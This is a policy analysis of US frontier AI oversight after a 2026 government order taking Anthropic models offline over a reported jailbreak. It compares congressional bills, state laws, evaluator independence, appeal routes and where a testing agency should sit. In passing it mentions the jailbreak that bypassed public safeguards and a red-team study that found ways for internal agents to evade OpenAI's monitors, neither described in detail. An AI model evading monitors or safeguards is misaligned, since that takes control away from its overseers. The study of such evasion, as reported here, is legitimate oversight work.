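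On the evening of 11 June, officials had good reason to worry. Anthropic had said publicly for two months that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. Now a major investor, which would lose money if Anthropic did badly, was reporting that the safeguards on the public version could be bypassed. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and a jailbreak can spread within hours. If the worst interpretation had been right, attackers could have used the model throughout a week of careful testing.

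The government also asked for a voluntary pause first, and its order could be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a bank. The order had some useful results, including the new filter and Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), which is very critical of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

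Critics can point first to how officials treated other companies' models. One official told Axios that those models posed no comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos, but the jailbreak had not shown Fable performing at that level either. Anthropic argued that no company could release a model if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall. That argument is hard to dispute, given how often AISI has found universal jailbreaks.

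Officials also gave inconsistent reasons. Sacks said the restriction would end once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, but another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Under the second condition, the models would stay offline even after a perfect fix.

The jailbreak does not explain the treatment of Mythos 5. Its users were vetted organisations that already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's filters gave them nothing new. A dispute about the Glasswing list may explain it instead. Officials had approved 111 additional organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The dispute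 would have been a reason to check the list, but Lutnick's order also cut off the American organisations on it.

Personal hostility may have contributed to the order. An unnamed source complained to Axios that Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". Pete Hegseth, who was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's ban, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. This does not prove retaliation, but a published test result would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

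The decision also hurt US allies. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. A week before the letter, Trump had signed a memorandum ordering the national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depended on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the government then made Anthropic do this to America's allies.

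A pause of a few days would have been defensible given what officials knew at the time, especially if it had applied only to Fable. A 19-day pause without a public reason is much harder to justify, since the main technical questions could have been answered in the first week.

### Licensing in practice

The day after the shutdown, one person told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and added that companies would not dare to cross the White House. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions...* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October.

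In an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission, officials decide by known criteria, and a company that goes ahead without permission faces a penalty. OpenAI had no legal duty to delay GPT-5.6, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models, and an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In practice, OpenAI needed permission and risked a penalty if it went ahead without it, but there were no known criteria to protect it from an arbitrary decision.

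The executive order's voluntary framework could have supplied them. The administration finished it by 3 August and invited Anthropic to the White House the next day to discuss the tests. The official who announced this did not say what the government would measure or how it would report the results, according to Rozen. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

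There are good reasons for some secrecy. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train their models on them, which would make the scores much less reliable. A hostile government might learn from the exact threshold which abilities the NSA fears most. Companies also hand over trade secrets during a review, and the government promises in the executive order to protect them. The Atlantic Council, which wants the criteria for restricting a model to be public, accepts that some technical details of the benchmark may have to stay classified.

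The arguments against secrecy are mainly about power. A company cannot plan a release around a standard it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to everyone. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model, or delays a company when the president's family has invested in its competitor. It also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders could not easily detect them.

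The government has a strong case for keeping the benchmark tasks secret, but little reason to hide the whole framework. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, or how a company can challenge it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that Trump created in October held its first official meeting on the 15th and adopted its charter. This began a 120-day period for settling how the government should deal with advanced AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The period therefore ends on about 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton leads the task force with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

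Its most practical project is a reporting system that Michael is building to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In June, the White House heard about a jailbreak because Jassy happened to have a call scheduled. A regular channel would help, provided that someone in government can test what the companies report.

The leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". For now they are relying partly on an accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September, which he has called "morally binding". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use risks, and the control of models.

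Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account. When Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 in June, he reserved the right to revise the licence requirements again if circumstances changed.

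## Who should test, who should decide, and who checks them

In June 2026 a few senior officials decided how much danger was too much, judged that Fable 5 exceeded it, and ordered the model offline. Anthropic had no quick way to appeal. Several bills in Congress would divide this work among different people. It consists of four jobs:

1. Set the standard, such as how much hacking ability is too much for a public release.
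2. Test whether a particular model meets the standard.
3. Decide whether the company may release the model.
4. Review that decision, and overturn it if it was illegal or the evidence does not support it.

Politicians, or officials who answer to them, should set the standard and make the decision, because both depend on how much risk the public will accept. Testing requires skilled engineers who would report the same result under any government. The reviewer does not need hacking skills but must not work for the person who made the decision.

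### What goes wrong when one body does several jobs

An agency that sets and applies its own standard can change the standard to get the result it wants. Even an honest agency may overlook a flaw in its test if nobody else uses it. A tester who works for the decision-maker may learn to avoid unwelcome results.

The United States has made these mistakes with other technologies. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress broke it up largely because the two roles conflicted. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators partly blamed those employees' conflicts of interest.

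The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for having the director of the NSA both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and determine which models exceed it, with "no outside validation" to catch a technical error.

The think tank wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These are non-profits that work for the government under long-term contracts, and it names four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already separates assessment from approval when it buys cloud software.

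Adding an assessor takes time and money. The Federation of American Scientists says this is manageable because these centres already work for the Pentagon, so the government would not have to build anything new. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and it sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Although the assessors would have no stake in a developer's profits, they might hesitate to contradict the department that funds them. The Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which are also federally funded research centres, could supply assessors with a different sponsor.

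### The bills in Congress

Three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The table compares them with a more modest bill and a framework that has not yet become a bill.

| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
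|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan draft, not yet introduced | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | The new regulator | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Sponsored by one Democrat, without the Republican who co-led the first version | Nobody sets binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department |
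| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by the House science committee in June | CAISI, for voluntary use | CAISI, if the company agrees | Nobody |
| Hazard-level framework | Published proposal | NIST, national laboratories, and security and health agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified |

Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

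Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft about two weeks later. Under the Act, evaluators would test a model before the company released it or used it internally. This would cover accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee the company's research, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties through unintended actions.

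The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the lag AISI has measured on cyber tasks, open-weight developers could catch up with the current frontier in half that time or less.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists among the releases of 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. But the administration has not told companies who decides or on what grounds, and a statute can specify both.

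The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license auditors, receive incident reports and write three sets of rules within 180 days (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill and is still discussing it with Obernolte.

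Without binding safety standards, an auditor can check little more than whether a company follows its own rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this point about an OpenAI plan in which the company would write its own safety framework and the auditor would check compliance with it. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked that the government set the standards.

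Congress could require binding standards for hacking first and add standards for other dangers once there are methods to measure them. The usual objection is that it is too early for binding standards because nobody agrees how to measure the dangers. Khan finds no accepted measure for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and considers even the measurement of hacking ability unsettled. But testers can at least agree on whether a model has taken over a simulated network.

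The AI Security and Innovation Act is the only one of these bills to have passed a committee, and the vote was unanimous. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise its funding until 2032. It would also make CAISI harder to abolish, which might help it recruit. According to Roll Call, Obernolte tried to remove a cap on how many top technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew the amendment because the right number was unclear. The bill would not give CAISI the power to make companies cooperate or to make officials take its findings into account.

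### Copying the rules for nuclear sites and germs

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026 hosted on The Washington Sun's website, proposes sorting models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The idea comes from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and laboratory biosafety levels. At biosafety level 1, scientists can study harmless bacteria on an open bench, while at level 4 they handle the Ebola virus in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply.

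The agencies would publish the AI levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. They would also test the levels against real incidents. Federal examiners inside the leading companies would then check that each model's safeguards matched its level. The framework would also require independent tests of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions, which the three regulatory bills do not emphasise.

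If the levels were published, companies would know what to expect, and outsiders could see whether the government treated similar models alike. But unlike a virus, which stays about as dangerous as when scientists classified it, a model can become more capable after its test, so examiners would have to reclassify models regularly.

The framework also does not specify who decides whether to release a model. If an examiner reported that a level 4 model had level 2 safeguards, the company could still release it unless another law prohibited the release.

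### State laws: disclosure and audits

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. None requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

| Law | In force | Incident reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
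| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Required | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The dates for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the audit requirement from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

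Under SB 53, a large developer sets most of its own safety standard by publishing a framework. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework for up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum fine also starts at $1 million. These are small sums for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the laws depend mostly on publicity and on other plaintiffs' ability to use the disclosures.

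Massachusetts may go further and require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate passed this requirement in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version omits it. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

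Companies complain that different state laws force them to do the same work several times. OpenAI's plan would address this by putting the common parts of the three state laws into a federal law that overrides them. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws on the day it passes such a bill, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests that replace them. A simple remedy would be to end each state duty only when a working federal duty replaces it.

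Opinion in Congress has moved against overriding the states. In September, Senate negotiators still planned for their bill to override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three regulatory bills now proposed would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

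### Private evaluators and who pays them

An independent verification organisation is a private auditor that the government licenses or accredits to check AI developers. These auditors depend on paying clients. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a bill Anthropic drafted and showed to lawmakers would let developers pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. That rule would stop developers from openly paying for a favourable result, but an evaluator who wanted next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

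Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. In an experiment for a 2013 paper, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to one group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far more honestly, and their factories then polluted less.

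A government could copy this by charging developers a fee and choosing the evaluator itself. Random assignment would be harder for AI than for pollution, because few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of them already do other work for the developers. According to the bill-summary site PRIA, the July version of the FRONTIER Act included conflict-of-interest rules and required the GAO, Congress's audit office, to monitor whether there were enough auditors.

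Government evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Someone who works in a company's office for years may start to see problems as the company does, or may hope for a better-paid job there. Bank regulators rotate their examiners for this reason. Even good examiners are of limited use if nobody acts on their findings. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023.

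Some companies have given private evaluators access without being legally required to. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November, giving access to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that these evaluators publish independently, but that OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

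This access has already produced criticism that a company would not have written about itself. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors (METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026). OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

The limits showed in November, when METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers cannot check whether this is true. A law could require the company to give the unredacted evidence to a government body, which would judge whether the redactions were justified.

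Companies can also refuse or withdraw voluntary access. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) therefore wanted legislation to require independent monitors at every company. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. That deadline will spread the practice, but it is a weaker guarantee than a statute.

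### When the evaluator misses its deadline

Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year, and a team needs six weeks to test one. Testing all twenty would take 120 team-weeks. Two teams working 48 weeks a year can provide only 96, so four models would go untested. Three teams would be enough on average, but if four models arrived together, one would wait six weeks. At the $50 million a week used in the earlier invented example, that wait would cost the model's developer $300 million.

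The law has to say whether a company can release a model if the government hasn't reached a decision in time. American law already has examples of both rules. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, but they can go ahead if officials do nothing. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, even if the FDA is late.

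Under OpenAI's plan, as under the merger rule, the developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish testing in time. An administration that disliked testing could therefore make the test meaningless by understaffing CAISI. Under the MONITOR Act, as under the drug rule, a late evaluation would delay the release and keep the model from defenders too.

Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act and the hazard-level framework, are less likely to finish late because they can start while the company is still building the model. They can still fall behind, so a law that relies on them also needs a rule for unfinished tests. The July FRONTIER Act required annual audits of the company. A late audit would not delay a release, but the public would have to rely on the previous year's findings. Late testing is not a problem under the AI Security and Innovation Act, because a company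 never has to wait for CAISI.

More money would reduce delays. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to decide by target dates. But deadlines can lead to rushed reviews. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that medicines approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA officials disputed their data.

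A compromise for AI would be to let vetted defenders use the model once the deadline passed, and to give the evaluator one short extension with a published reason. The company could then release the model unless a named official signed an order to stop it. The company would know the longest it might have to wait, and someone would have to take responsibility for releasing or blocking the model.

### When the government wants to punish a company

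An administration might want to hurt a company that has criticised it or refused a military contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this a realistic concern, so an assessment of each design should cover how easily officials could misuse it.

Under the MONITOR Act, officials could leave an application unanswered. A company can challenge the reasons given in a written refusal, but it has much less to challenge if it gets no answer. Courts can order an agency to stop delaying, though by then a competitor may have won the customers. A good report from an independent private auditor would make the delay harder to justify.

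The SAFE AI Act would put the standards, the evaluators and the power to block a model under the same government. The evaluators would also learn companies' secrets. The Act's sponsors promise due process and emergency powers limited to serious and immediate danger, but the White House has already removed one CAISI director after four days. Evaluators who expect the same treatment might not contradict a Commerce Secretary who has made up his mind.

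Officials would find private auditors under the FRONTIER Act harder to control, but could threaten their licences. In the July version, the Commerce Secretary alone appointed the Under Secretary who issued those licences, with no Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* suggests that this was a drafting quirk, since the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries. The hazard framework's published levels would also protect companies, because a company could point out that the government had left alone a rival at the same level.

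The state laws give officials the least room for revenge. An attorney general has to sue and prove a violation in court, and the penalty for a single violation is limited.

Anthropic's draft bill would also require the Commerce Department to go to court to block a release, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

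Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The high threshold is a bigger problem than the need to go to a judge, because a judge can issue a temporary order within hours. It is very difficult to prove that a disaster is imminent before anyone has misused the model, and once someone has, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

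A new law would not by itself remove existing powers. If the Commerce Department could not meet the conditions for a blocking order, it could still send the company an export-control letter. Companies can usually ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary, but in 2018 Congress exempted most export-control decisions from such review. A bill meant to protect companies from arbitrary orders therefore has to specify when officials may use export controls on a model's users.

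Aviation offers a good model for fast review. The FAA can suspend a pilot's or airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer that question within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. On this timetable, Anthropic could have had a ruling on whether there was an emergency by 19 June, a week after the order and eleven days before the department lifted the controls on Fable.

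Some of the evidence in an AI case would be secret. The board would need members with security clearances, and the company would need a cleared lawyer who could read evidence that its executives could not. This would be awkward, but American courts already hear criminal cases that involve classified evidence. The board could publish its decision even if it had to keep some of its reasons secret.

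### Where a testing body should sit

The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. CAISI could become a separate agency within the Commerce Department, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. The table shows the likely effects of the main choices.

| Home | Expertise | Secrecy | Trust |
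|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Measurement and standards, but little knowledge of attackers | Mostly open work | Companies can cooperate with a body that does not regulate them, but other agencies can ignore it |
| Separate agency within Commerce | Much the same staff, with more freedom to hire | Could publish or keep results secret | More influence, but under a secretary who promotes American business |
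| Energy Department | Nuclear scientists and very powerful computers | Experienced with classified work | Used to dangerous technology, but has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies |
| Department of War | Military knowledge and, through the NSA, expert hackers | The most secret | A major customer of AI companies, and recently in court with one |
| Independent agency | Would have to hire or borrow nearly everyone | Depends on its statute | Furthest from other departments' interests, but slow to build |

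The State Department knows how to negotiate with other governments but has little of the technical staff that testing needs.

Those who want the Energy Department to do the testing can point to the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would create a secure testing programme there. Companies could not sell an advanced system across state lines until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The testers would examine the system's training data and weights as well as its behaviour.

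The department's laboratories are well suited to nuclear tests but have less of an advantage in hacking, where commercial software changes quickly and the best testers often work for private companies. Secrecy would also make it harder to share results with AISI or the maintainers of vulnerable software. The department could run only the classified tests and leave the rest to a civilian body, which is roughly how the TRAINS taskforce already works.

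The Department of War would be a poor choice to run the testing. It buys AI for the armed forces, so it would be testing its own suppliers. A bad result could disrupt its plans, and a good one could look like a reward to the supplier. Companies and foreign governments might also suspect that it wanted to use the vulnerabilities it found.

NIST has the opposite problem. It has a long record of working with industry on measurements that both sides accept, but housing CAISI there did not stop the administration from ignoring its tests or halting its reports. Moving CAISI up within Commerce would bring it closer to the secretary. That would give it more access, but the secretary would also decide on releases under the SAFE AI Act and is supposed to promote American companies abroad.

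An independent agency would avoid this conflict, but the law cannot fully guarantee its independence. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president must be free to dismiss the single director of a powerful executive agency. A new agency would also need time to recruit, and experienced testers are scarce.

Emergencies may call for another department. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. CISA belongs to that department and knows which hospitals and power companies are under attack, so it might recognise an emergency sooner than Commerce. But the company would then answer to two departments that could each shut down its model, and Congress would need to say which one prevails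 when they disagree.

The most practical choice for now is probably a separate civilian agency within Commerce that can use the Energy Department's laboratories. It would keep CAISI's staff and its agreements with companies, and Congress could create it without building a new department. The law could help protect the agency from the secretary by requiring it to send its full results to Congress and publish an unclassified summary by a fixed date. A secretary could still dismiss the director, but Congress and the public would see if the summary did not appear.
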